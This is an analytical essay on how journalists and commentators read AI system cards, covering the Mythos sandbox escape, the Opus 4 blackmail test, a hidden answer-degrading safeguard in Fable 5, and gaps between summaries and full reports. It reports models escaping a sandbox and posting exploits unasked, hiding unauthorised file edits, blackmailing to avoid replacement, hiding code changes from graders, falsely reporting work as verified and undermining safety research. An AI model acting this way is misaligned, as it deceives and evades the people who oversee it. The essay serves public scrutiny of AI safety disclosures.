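The footnote just before it on the same page is more important. Anthropic explained there that the computer in the test was separate from the system running the model. The model did not show that it could reach any of Anthropic's internal systems or its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which it would need to operate independently of the company. Anthropic also wrote that all the most severe incidents involved earlier versions, and that the final model was greatly improved but not completely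 free of such behaviour.

Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), published three days after the card, keeps the main distinction between the escape attempt, which the testers had instructed, and the model's posting of information online, which went beyond their instructions. Its opening line is less careful because it says the model accessed the internet "without authorisation" before the article explains the instruction.

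Futurism also reported that the model had published its exploits "without being asked to", and quoted the footnote about the sandwich. It described other episodes in the card, including one in which the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change and then kept those edits out of the change history. Like Anthropic, Futurism called such concealment rare. Anthropic put the rate for earlier versions at below 0.001% of interactions.

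A retelling on NetEase, a Chinese internet portal, kept the email and the lunch in the park but got the central fact wrong. According to this account, the researchers expected the AI to stay put, and "no one told it to do this". In fact the simulated user had told the model both to escape and to send the message.

These three accounts are too few to show how the press in general covered the escape, and none comes from a large national news organisation. They do show that the same passage could lead to a fairly careful report and a false one within a short time. One good way to check the coverage against the card is to use the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI incidents that lists the card beside news stories that draw on it and links to the full document.

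Journalists could also have misread Anthropic's overall verdict on the model, since either half would be misleading if quoted alone. In the same chapter, the company called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but wrote that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in more danger because they hire the expert for harder climbs. Likewise, people give a more capable model harder work and watch it less closely, so its rare failures can do more damage.

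### How reporters read the cards

There seems to be no published survey or interview study of how reporters use system cards, and no detailed newsroom account of covering one. That leaves the articles themselves, which contain a few clues.

One clue is that Axios and Nolan both published on 23 May 2025, the day after the release. If the Opus 4 card had about as many words per page as the much longer Fable 5 card, it had roughly 30,000 words and would have taken about two hours to read. A reporter could have read it all, but both articles also covered the launch of two new models, and Axios had questioned executives at Anthropic's developer conference on release day.

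The blackmail test, the missing dataset, Apollo's advice and the passages on self-preservation all appear between pages 22 and 31 of the original card. Reporters who used these details may have read the alignment chapter and little else, searched the document for particular words, or followed a tip from a colleague, a press officer or somebody on social media. The articles would look much the same in each case.

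The card was also awkward to find at first. Willison linked directly to the PDF because there didn't seem to be a web page introducing it. A journalist who relied on the company's announcement could easily have missed the card, though most outlets in the sample evidently found it.

News stories show which findings journalists picked, whether they named the card and which test conditions they included, but not how much of the card they read, whether they had an advance copy, or whether they took a quotation from the card or from another outlet. Researchers could settle much of this by interviewing twenty or thirty reporters soon after a major release about how they wrote their stories.

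### What studies of health news add

The closest research concerns health news, where journalists also report on long technical documents that few readers will open. *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, BMJ, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories that followed.

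The researchers counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it went further than anything in the paper it covered. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice to readers than the paper gave, a claim that one thing causes another when the study had found only a correlation, and a conclusion about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the press release did | News stories that contained it, if the press release did not | Odds ratio |
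|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Human conclusions from non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

An odds ratio divides the odds of something in one group by its odds in another. For causal claims, the odds that a story exaggerated were about 81 to 19 (4.3) when the press release exaggerated and about 18 to 82 (0.22) when it did not. The ratio is about 19, and the published figure is 20 because the percentages used here are rounded. The estimates are imprecise, and for conclusions about humans the plausible range is 15 to 211.

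These figures suggest that much of the exaggeration people blame on journalists was already in the material universities sent them. Sumner and colleagues hold scientists mostly responsible, because scientists normally approve their university's press releases. Exaggeration also did not clearly increase news coverage. About 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

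The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because the researchers only observed what universities and newspapers did. A press officer and a journalist could independently overstate a tempting result, though other evidence shows that science reporters rely heavily on press releases. The study also measured exaggeration against the original paper. That paper may itself exaggerate, which would make the measured rates too low, or be so cautious that a stronger statement is fair. The study covered only UK health research and national print and online news from a single year.

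Bratton, Adams and colleagues later repeated the analysis on UK press releases from 2014 and 2015, in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019). They found much the same pattern for causal claims and animal research but no significant link for advice, where news was slightly less exaggerated when the press release was exaggerated. They think advice may be hard to score fairly, since a journalist who adds a sensible warning can look like one who exaggerates. They also cite a Dutch study by Schat and colleagues in which exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so the earlier finding that exaggeration does not increase coverage is less secure than the rest.

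Caveats are more relevant to system cards than exaggeration is. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) added 534 press releases from scientific journals to the earlier set of university releases. Only about 15% of the relevant releases contained a caveat, but the odds that a news story would carry a caveat were more than nine times as high when the release had one. Releases with caveats did not get less coverage.

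The same Cardiff University group then ran an experiment with nine press offices and 312 press releases, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). They randomly chose some releases for suggested changes, such as more cautious wording for correlations or an explicit statement of what the study could show. The offices were free to refuse the changes, and many releases in the comparison group were already cautious.

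That weakened the test. Headlines matched the strength of the evidence in 56% of news stories from the group with suggested rewording and 52% of the others, a small but statistically significant gain. The main claims in the stories did not improve significantly. When the researchers compared releases by their final content, the gap in headlines was much larger, 60% against 32%, but that comparison was not randomized. Only 20% of stories explained what the evidence could support even when the press release had done so, and none did when it had not.

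Unlike this material, a system card is the primary report, with no peer-reviewed paper behind it to serve as a baseline. The nearest thing to a press release is the launch announcement, which was the source of the claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws. Universities also tend to exaggerate good news, whereas the blackmail result was embarrassing for Anthropic. However, a frightening result can also advertise how powerful a model is.

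The samples also differ in size. Sumner and colleagues had hundreds of press releases, some exaggerated and some not, so they could test whether the exaggerated ones led to more exaggerated news. Ten news reports on one system card share a single source, so they cannot show how the coverage would have changed if the card had been worded differently. A proper study would need dozens of cards and launch announcements, and would check each news story against both.

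Still, the health research gives developers a reason to put the condition in the same sentence as the number. Anthropic disclosed that the model had only two options, but only in the paragraph after the 84%, where a hurried reporter could miss it. It could have written, "Forced to choose between blackmail and replacement by a system with the same values, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs." Some headline writers would still have cut the condition, but any reporter who copied the sentence would have included it.

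## The Claude Fable 5 card: how a hidden safeguard was found

Reporters who covered the blackmail test and the sandbox escape left out conditions that Anthropic had disclosed. Readers can also miss a disclosure altogether, especially in a longer card. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the 319-page card that the model would deliberately give weaker help to people working on frontier AI development, without telling them. Within about two days, readers had spread the passage, Fortune and Wired had reported the dispute, and Anthropic had apologised and made the safeguard visible.

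### What Anthropic disclosed

Fable 5 came with new filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training one model on another's answers). When one of these filters caught a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

Under the safeguard for AI development, Fable would still answer requests itself, but less well. The safeguard covered topics such as building the systems that train very large models or designing the chips that do the computing. To weaken the answers, Anthropic could change a request before the model processed it, push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction ("steering vectors"), or add a small set of trained adjustments to the model ("parameter-efficient fine-tuning"). Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

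In the original passage, which Willison quoted the next day, Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some to ignore the rule.

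Anthropic did not explain why it had hidden the safeguard until it gave up the secrecy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard. Someone who sees a notice each time a filter blocks a request can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. A visible filter therefore has to be sturdier, and Anthropic needed more time to build one. An invisible filter could be narrower, block fewer harmless requests by mistake, and ship sooner.

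The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because it leaves out the harm to people whose answers the safeguard never changed. A researcher who got faulty training code from Fable could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer. The 0.03% estimate measures how often the safeguard would act, and many more people than that had reason to doubt Fable's answers.

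### From a forum comment to an apology

On 9 June a reader of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, posted a link to Anthropic's card. Another reader pasted the passage about the hidden safeguard into the thread 52 minutes later.

| Minutes after the link | What a reader picked out | Where it is in the card |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About twenty benchmark scores | Mostly the capabilities chapter, from page 251 |
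| 13 | Signs that the model knows when some of its reckless actions are wrong | Executive summary |
| 44 | A link to Hacker News itself, in a list of blocked websites | The last two pages |
| 52 | The hidden safeguard | Section 1.5 |
| 54 | Worse answers to users who talk about suicide and self-harm | Executive summary |

Another comment, 35 minutes in, praised Anthropic for letting a slightly weaker model answer requests that might otherwise have been refused outright. The commenter seems to have known only about the visible filters.

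Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded the same day in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He quoted the passage at length and argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is itself misaligned. He found the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. He objected to the hidden one, which he thought had more to do with protecting the company's lead than with safety.

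On 10 June Willison linked to a post by Jonathon Ready that had drawn attention to the passage, and wrote that he believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Fortune covered the dispute the same day. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the backlash began within hours of the release and came from both open-source researchers who often criticise Anthropic and safety experts who usually side with it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the measure "secret sabotage". Goldman also noted that developers had complained earlier in the year that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse.

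Anthropic gave Fortune and Wired the same apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff." It reversed its decision no later than the second day after the release, and perhaps on the first. Fortune's article, with a headline about the reversal, is time-stamped 1:43 PM on 10 June, but Fortune may have updated an earlier version. Willison, who credited the scoop to Maxwell Zeff of Wired, posted his note on 11 June.

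Under the new arrangement, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests and users would see a notice each time, as already happened for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic kept the restriction, although Willison would have preferred it to drop the whole category. It also warned users that the filters might block more harmless requests while it refined them, so the correction probably inconvenienced some developers whom the hidden version would have left alone. Few people can have tried the visible version at first, because Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June to comply with US export controls and did not restore it until 1 July (Willison, 2026).

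By then, the story was already being misreported. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had noticed Fable quietly sending requests to a lesser model, and that Anthropic had not disclosed this in the documentation. Both claims are wrong. Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in the card and stated there that Fable would not hand these requests to another model. The mistake matters because it credits the discovery to people using the model, while the earliest reports all trace it to people reading the card.

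### Was the passage buried?

Goldman called the paragraph "buried", Willison described the policy as "tucked away" in the card, and Lambert wrote that it fell "under the fold". The newsletter Natural 20 put it under a heading about a hidden safeguard that most people would miss.

Anthropic describes the safeguard in Section 1.5 of the revised card (pages 13 and 14) and returns to it in Section 2.4.3.1 (from page 54), which covers the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Section 7.6 (page 250) concerns the initial version of the safeguard and the welfare of the model.

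The first version seems to have had almost the same layout. Anthropic's change log for 11 June lists edits to existing text in those three sections but does not mention moving them. A post dated 9 June by the firm Digital Applied (2026) provides some further evidence, since the pages it cites for four results are each within two pages of where the matching section starts in the revised copy. The main description must therefore have begun on or near page 13. Someone who started at the executive summary and skipped the contents list would have reached it after roughly 1,300 words, or about five minutes.

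Most people would not have understood the methods, but the wording made it clear to anyone that Anthropic would not tell users when the safeguard was working. Anthropic put the reason, the methods and the estimated effect in one passage, so a reader could paste all of it into a comment, as one did.

The complaint is much fairer if it refers to the documents that most people read instead of the card. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn", but it covered only cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and a new rule on keeping customers' data for 30 days. It left out AI development. It also wrote that users would be told whenever a filter passed their request to Opus 4.8. This was true of the three filters it had listed, but readers would naturally have concluded that Fable had no hidden ones.

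The executive summary also omits the weaker help for AI researchers. It describes the added safeguards as blocking tasks in high-risk domains "such as biology and cybersecurity". The change log lists no edits to the summary apart from general fixes to spelling and format, so the first version almost certainly had the same omission.

The headings don't help either. Section 1.5 is titled "Novel safeguards", which would attract someone curious about safeguards but not a developer wondering whether Fable would help with a training system. Anthropic writes of "competitive use safeguards" in Section 7.6 of the revised card but of safeguards for "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model) in Section 1.5, so someone searching for one phrase could miss the other section.

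Anthropic left the safeguard out of both short accounts, one of which claimed to be complete, though it did not hide the passage deep in the card. One more sentence in each account would have been enough. Lack of space probably wasn't the reason, since the launch post includes an anecdote about the model playing Pokémon.

Section 1.5 of the card now has only the new description. Anthropic acknowledges the change in the log but does not reproduce the old wording, so readers who want to know what caused the dispute have to rely on copies made by people like Lambert and Willison.

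### People who read cards for others

The readers who passed the news of the safeguard on to everyone else work at very different speeds.

Forum commenters are the fastest and least systematic. They can find something striking within minutes, but nobody is responsible for covering the whole document, and a long list of benchmark scores may appear next to a joke about the card's length.

Willison publishes within a day or so. His note on the passage is a long excerpt with a few sentences of opinion, and he added an update when Anthropic changed course. He does not explain terms such as "steering vectors", so he evidently expects his readers to know them or not to mind. He also uses the slogan "Pay me to send you less!" to offer sponsors a monthly digest of the most important developments.

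Mowshowitz is slower and far more thorough. His review of the Fable 5.1 card in Don't Worry About the Vase runs to 4,544 words, which is long for a blog post but short next to a card of more than 200 pages. He says he wants it to be broadly readable, though he assumes some familiarity with system cards, and he advises confused readers to ask one of three AI models, two of them Anthropic's. He also covers some topics in separate posts. In *Fable and Mythos*, published under the name thezvi, he discussed model welfare and said he expected to make such posts a regular feature, at least for Claude models. Someone who reads only his main review of a card may miss a whole chapter.

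Other commentators make video walkthroughs, which viewers may find easier than text. But a presenter who speaks at 150 words a minute and never stops to explain anything gets through about 9,000 words in an hour, roughly a ninth of the Fable 5 card. An hour-long video therefore has to leave out most of the card.

Institutional reviewers take even longer. Simula published its analysis while the models were unavailable, at least three days and possibly more than two weeks after the card came out. Simula also criticised the "covert safeguard", but Anthropic had already changed it by then.

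Because Mowshowitz concentrates on changes, a weakness that persists from one model to the next will get less attention each time. Readers also struggle to notice what a developer has left out. Simula reported that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, which nobody could have seen from the new card alone.

Commentators' own interests must also affect what they notice. Willison is a programmer, Lambert trains models, and many of their readers do similar work, so they are well placed to see a problem with code or AI research. They are less likely to ask how the model answers a teenager with an eating disorder, or how well it works in a language none of them speaks. One commenter noticed the self-harm result within an hour, but it was in the executive summary, and the comment expressed surprise without analysing the evidence.

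### Why the correction came so quickly

One can read the episode as a success for disclosure. Anthropic designed a restriction that users would have found very hard to detect, then described it publicly in enough detail for critics to object. Without the card, the restriction might have stayed hidden until an employee or a determined researcher revealed it. The company then changed course without a court order or a new law, and recorded the change.

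The other reading is that the system worked because the passage mattered to the people who read system cards. Three of the critics Goldman quoted were Lambert, Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, and Behnam Neyshabur, who once helped lead Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist. All three work in the field that the safeguard targeted. If Anthropic had silently weakened answers about tenancy law for 0.03% of traffic, tenants' advisers probably would not have been reading page 13 on launch day.

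Some evidence suggests that the critics were not motivated purely by self-interest. Ball works on policy, and he complained partly that the episode strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety talk to protect a monopoly. Lambert accepted visible filters that could also disrupt his work. He objected more to the deception than to losing a tool, and people outside AI research could share that objection.

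The passage was also unusually easy to act on, because nobody had to interpret a test or dispute a method, and Anthropic could extend the visible fallback it already used for other subjects. It had no such remedy for the decline in answers about suicide and self-harm. The company wrote that new standing instructions on its own website had largely fixed the problem there, and that it was still working on it in training for future models. Businesses that build on the model directly don't get those instructions automatically.

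The UK AI Security Institute's finding on Mythos 5 compromising safety research is arguably more serious than a restriction on a few organisations. Simula complained that Anthropic had reported this and other regressions quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The finding does not seem to have caused nearly as much outcry as the restriction, and a quick change to a filter would not have fixed it.

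The second reading therefore seems the better guide to what will happen next time, although a single case can't settle it. Disclosure brought a rapid correction here because the affected people were reading and the fix was simple. Readers who relied on the executive summary gained less, because Anthropic revised three sections of the report but the summary still does not mention any restriction on AI development.

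## The Claude Fable 5 executive summary compared with the full report

Anthropic left the restriction on AI development out of the Fable 5 card's executive summary, which is a reason to compare the summary with the rest of the card. The summary is about 850 words on two pages, roughly 1% of the card, and takes less than four minutes to read. Few people will read much further, and most readers will be unable to notice a mistake in the summary.

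The table compares the summary's main claims about risk and safeguards with the matching parts of the body in the July copy of the card. "Fair compression" means the summary is shorter but leaves the same impression. "Omission" means it leaves out something that would change the impression, and "softening" means it uses milder terms than the body.

| Subject | In the executive summary | In the body | Difference |
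|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment risk, the danger of serious harm from a model's own misaligned actions | "Low" until 25 June, "very low" since | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview | Error, now corrected, and an omission |
| Risks that come with general release | "New pathways" for harm, without details | The model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments | Omission |
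| Pace of improvement | On "the expected trendline" | Above the earlier trend line, by about as much as Mythos Preview | Softening |
| Outside test of AI research skill | "Consistent" with Anthropic's conclusion | The testers called their work preliminary and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability | Softening |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Below the threshold for novel weapons, but a "much less clear judgment" than before | The same, with the reasons on each side | Fair compression |
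| Cyber skill | Far ahead of Opus 4.8, modestly ahead of Mythos Preview | The same on most tests | Fair compression |
| Cyber safeguards | "Extremely difficult" to break, "though not impossible" | Most outside testers failed, but the UK AI Security Institute made partial progress | Softening |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Very rare | Very rare overall, but Fable 5 refused political requests more often than other recent models | Omission |
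| Suicide and self-harm | "Some regressions", largely dealt with on Anthropic's website | A low score in longer conversations without the website's standing instructions, and a high one with them | Softening |
| Coding and computer-use safety | Between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | True for harmful computer tasks, but worse than both on malicious coding requests | Error, or a reference to other tests |
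| Awareness of being tested or graded | Significant, "as with Opus 4.8" | Reasoning about grading was more common than in Opus 4.8 | Softening |
| Outside tests on safety research | Not mentioned | Worse results than earlier models | Omission |

Nearly all of the summary's omissions and softened claims make the model look a little better than the full report does, though the one certain error made it look worse. The summary also includes unwelcome findings, among them that the model sometimes takes destructive actions while aware that it is breaking the rules, and that its written reasoning has become harder to follow.

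### One wrong word for sixteen days

When Anthropic published the card on 9 June, it rated alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in Section 2.4. Two days later it corrected chart labels, spelling and a benchmark setting, but left the summary's rating unchanged. According to the change log in the July copy, Anthropic changed the rating "to match Section 2.4" on 25 June. The error had stood for 16 days, including the few days in June when the public could use Fable 5.

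A rating like this has no number behind it, so readers have only the word to go by. In the same card, Anthropic also calls the catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low, but higher than for any previous model", and adds that it is very uncertain. Anyone who read only the first version of the summary could have thought that Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment the same as the risk from those weapons.

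A reporter who checked the card against Anthropic's launch post would have found the word "low" in both, which could have seemed to confirm the mistake. In the post, "low" described how often the model showed misaligned behaviour in automated tests, such as deceiving a user, whereas the rating in the card describes the chance that such behaviour leads to serious harm.

The error could also have hidden a real change. In the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". A reader with the original June card who compared the two summaries would have found "low" in both and concluded that Anthropic saw no more danger than before.

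Regular reviewers focus on what has changed, so they are unlikely to catch mistakes like this. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi wrote that he would gloss over whatever had not changed. Anthropic introduced the rating with the phrase "our overall assessment remains", which gives such reviewers reason to think they can safely move on.

The corrected sentence is still incomplete. In Section 2.4, Anthropic rates the risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The summary includes only the first half, so its readers learn that the risk is very low and unchanged, but not that it had risen two months earlier. Copying the rating word for word would have avoided both the error and the omission.

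The summary also refers only vaguely to "new pathways" for harm. In the body, Anthropic explains that one of these involves major governments. If officials used a misaligned model very widely, it could influence which information and ideas reached decision-makers, or exploit weaknesses in critical systems. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, partly because governments are slow to adopt new technology and partly because it has found no sign that the model has such aims. But it acknowledges that it can see little of how governments use its models, which makes it harder to rule out a hidden behaviour that an outside party planted through the training data. Legislators and officials are the readers most likely to stop at the summary, which does not mention that this risk concerns their own work.

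### Milder wording on AI research

Anthropic checks whether each new model could automate the work of its own researchers, because that might speed up AI development beyond anyone's control. In the summary, it concludes that Mythos 5 "remains well below the capability level of our human engineers". The evidence in the body is more mixed than a reader of the summary would guess.

Mythos 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of Anthropic's automated research tasks. The exception was building a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, where it passed 85.3% of the complex checks against a threshold of 90%. Anthropic says it can therefore no longer use these tasks to show that a model falls short, and it now relies mainly on how the model performs in daily work.

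Much of that evidence needs no technical training to follow. Anthropic took a sample of 886 everyday uses by its staff and had Claude look for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it was not. In one case it told a colleague that a new release looked healthy after checking for only one kind of error, while tens of thousands of other errors were accumulating. A sentence about these mistakes in the executive summary would have told lay readers more about why the company thinks its engineers are still ahead than the bare statement that they are.

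The phrase "on the expected trendline" also suggests that nothing unusual had happened, although Mythos Preview had jumped above the line that earlier leading models followed and Mythos 5 had stayed above it. On Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.91 and Mythos 5 scored 161.29. Anthropic argues that if AI were speeding up its own development, the gap between the models and the line should keep growing, and it did not grow between April and June. The argument is reasonable, although two models are very little evidence of a trend.

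In the summary, Anthropic says its conclusion is consistent with the findings of METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do by themselves. The body includes a long extract from those findings. METR ran an early copy of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it prioritised poorly. METR judged that the model probably could not "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

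The summary's word "consistent" is accurate, and METR used it about its own results, but readers will take it as a firmer endorsement than METR gave. METR did not say that the model was well below human engineers. It could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities with the tasks it had, and it said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. It also relied partly on evidence Anthropic had supplied, so its agreement is less independent than it sounds.

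Anthropic similarly played down the model's awareness of being tested. The summary's phrase "As with Opus 4.8" implies that the problem had stayed the same. But in Section 2.4, Anthropic writes that during training Mythos 5 reasoned more about how it would be graded than earlier models did, including Opus 4.8, and that it more often mentioned being tested. Anthropic accepts that the resulting risks could be higher than for earlier models, but thinks they probably did not undermine its overall conclusions.

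In the same section, Anthropic admits that technical errors exposed the model's written reasoning to the training process in a small fraction of cases, as had happened with some earlier models. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that hides its aims. This matters a lot to specialists, but few lay readers would miss it if the executive summary left it out. It is harder to defend leaving out a comparison that changes "the same as before" to "worse than before".

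### The figures behind two claims

The summary contains no test scores, which keeps it short, but the same phrase can therefore describe a trivial change or a large one. The clearest example is "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

There was no real decline for single messages, to which Mythos 5 responded safely more than 99% of the time. The decline was in longer conversations, in which a Claude model plays a user following a script by Anthropic's policy experts. A conversation counts as a success only if the model under test behaves appropriately throughout.

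| Model | Appropriate without standing instructions | Appropriate on Anthropic's website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | Not available there |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | Not available there |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |

Without standing instructions, the scores fall with each new generation, and Mythos 5 made at least one misstep in nearly half of the conversations. The margins of error are wide, though. If they are the usual 95% margins, the combined margin for comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview is the square root of 14² + 13², or about 19 percentage points, so the 16-point difference between them could be due to chance. The 20-point gap with Sonnet 4.6 is larger than its combined margin of about 17 points, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

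With the website's instructions, Fable 5 did better than any other model in the table. Anthropic's statement that the updates "largely" dealt with the problem is therefore fair for people who use its website, but less reassuring for customers of businesses that have to write their own instructions. The fix was uneven even on the website, where Anthropic found that the new instructions did less to stop the model from agreeing that self-harm is an effective way to cope.

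Anthropic could have put most of this in 35 words: "In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview. On our website, where Fable 5 follows extra instructions, the figure was 96%." A parent, or a charity that wants to build a support service on the model, could then see that the setting makes more difference than the version.

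The other claim concerns misuse of the model as a coding assistant. Anthropic gave 61 malicious requests, such as requests to write harmful software, to Mythos 5 and ran each one ten times without additional safeguards. The model refused 90.25% of the time, compared with 95.24% for Opus 4.8 and 95.41% for Mythos Preview. In the body of the report, Anthropic says the model complied "slightly more frequently" than the other two.

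"Slightly" fits the refusal rates, which differ by about five points. But the rate of failing to refuse matters more to a potential victim, and it roughly doubled, from 4.76% for Opus 4.8 to 9.75% for Mythos 5. With only 61 requests, a handful of badly handled ones could account for the whole difference, so the doubling is more a warning sign than a precise estimate. In the same test, Mythos 5 also helped with 99.64% of the legitimate security requests, more than either predecessor, so it had become more willing to help with both harmful and legitimate requests.

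Mythos 5 refused 85.71% of harmful tasks that involve operating a computer. As stated in the summary, this is between Opus 4.8, at 81.70%, and Mythos Preview, at 93.75%, but its result on the coding test is not between theirs.

### Simula's review

*The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis* reviews the Fable 5 card alongside four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how open and checkable the documents are, without testing the models. Michael A. Riegler led the work with five colleagues for the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula. The full analysis appears in Simula's *CAISS reports*, and the centre also published a short article about the findings.

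On contamination, Simula found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google but had stopped publishing some details it used to include. A reviewer who looked only at cards from a single month would have missed this decline.

One of Simula's main findings was that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Simula says some depend on Anthropic's internal test software, private methods, very large computing budgets, or versions of the model that the public cannot use. According to the card, Anthropic did run its cyber tests on a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards, which is open only to vetted partners. Anthropic also says that competition makes it hard to be fully open about its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. Those unpublished measures are part of its case that the model has not crossed the threshold for automated research. Simula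 found similar practices across the industry.

The criticism most relevant to the summary is that regressions appear under a reassuring headline. Simula calls this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence showed. It found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the pattern common to the whole frontier industry.

For self-harm, the criticism is about half right. Anthropic did call the results regressions in the summary, but only in the third sentence of a paragraph that opened by saying the models "perform similarly to our previous models", and it gave no figures. Simula's article is also incomplete, because it mentions only a decline in the model's ability to handle self-harm risks, while the tests found an improvement for Fable 5 on Anthropic's own website.

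Simula has a stronger case on safety research, since the summary omits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was far more likely than older models to compromise such research. However, Simula's article omits an important condition of this outside testing, which is that the model was continuing work that already contained such actions. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not considering the result actively dangerous. The condition makes the result less alarming, but it doesn't explain why the new model did so much worse than older ones in the same position. The summary could have stated both the finding and the condition in one sentence. Simula may also have lost the condition when it condensed its own report.

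### The dispute over prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Simula's article says Mythos 5 and its safeguards are less effective at blocking these attacks. Anthropic says in the summary that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on one outside test of resistance to them.

Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI models to find their weaknesses, ran that test. It chose attacks that had worked against several models and measured how often they succeeded after one, ten and a hundred attempts. Anthropic separately reports tests in which attackers adapt to the model as it writes code, operates a computer or browses the web. A model can do better than its predecessors against a fixed set of attacks but worse against attackers who adapt, so Simula and Anthropic could both be right. Simula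 does not name the test on which it saw a decline in its article.

In the body of the card, Anthropic calls "the Mythos models" its most resilient against prompt injection to date. Because this statement covers Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 together, it would be true even if Mythos 5 were less resilient than Mythos Preview.

The claim about coding and computer use may refer to the same tests. If Anthropic meant prompt injection when it wrote that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 did worse than one of them on both coding and computer use, and Simula is right that there was a decline on those tests. If Anthropic meant requests from malicious users, the statement is wrong for coding, where Mythos 5 refused less often than either model. A reader of the summary can't tell which tests Anthropic meant, and would probably not think to ask after reading "broadly comparably".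 Anthropic and Simula could each have prevented the confusion by naming the tests.

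## Plain-language pages published by Anthropic and OpenAI

Most people will never open a long technical document to read its executive summary. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish short accounts on the web, which a legislator or parent is more likely to find. Anthropic (2026) condenses each system card into a separate entry on its website's Transparency Hub. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) covers one model, GPT-6 Astra, in seven numbered points.

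Anthropic describes the Hub entries as "accessible highlights" of its technical assessments, and each entry links to the card it summarises. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-sized model released on 28 September, has about 1,500 words and takes six minutes to read. It starts with basic facts, such as the release date and the kinds of training data, then describes a few safety tests. For capabilities, Anthropic refers readers to Section 8 of the card. Anthropic doesn't name an audience, but the latest entries explain what an API is (the service developers use to build a model into their own products), which engineers would already know.

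OpenAI's overview is an executive summary on its own web page, about 850 words and almost identical to the first section of the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI doesn't name an audience either. It explains "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test) but not "checkpoint encryption" or "full trajectories", so the page will suit reporters and customers who already follow AI better than newcomers.

### Rewriting a finding in plain language

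One of the clearest passages on the Hub concerns dishonesty. During some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from the automated grader so that its work would pass. To test whether a model would admit this, the testers took records of those sessions and asked the model to summarise the work, without asking about the hidden changes. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2% of the time.

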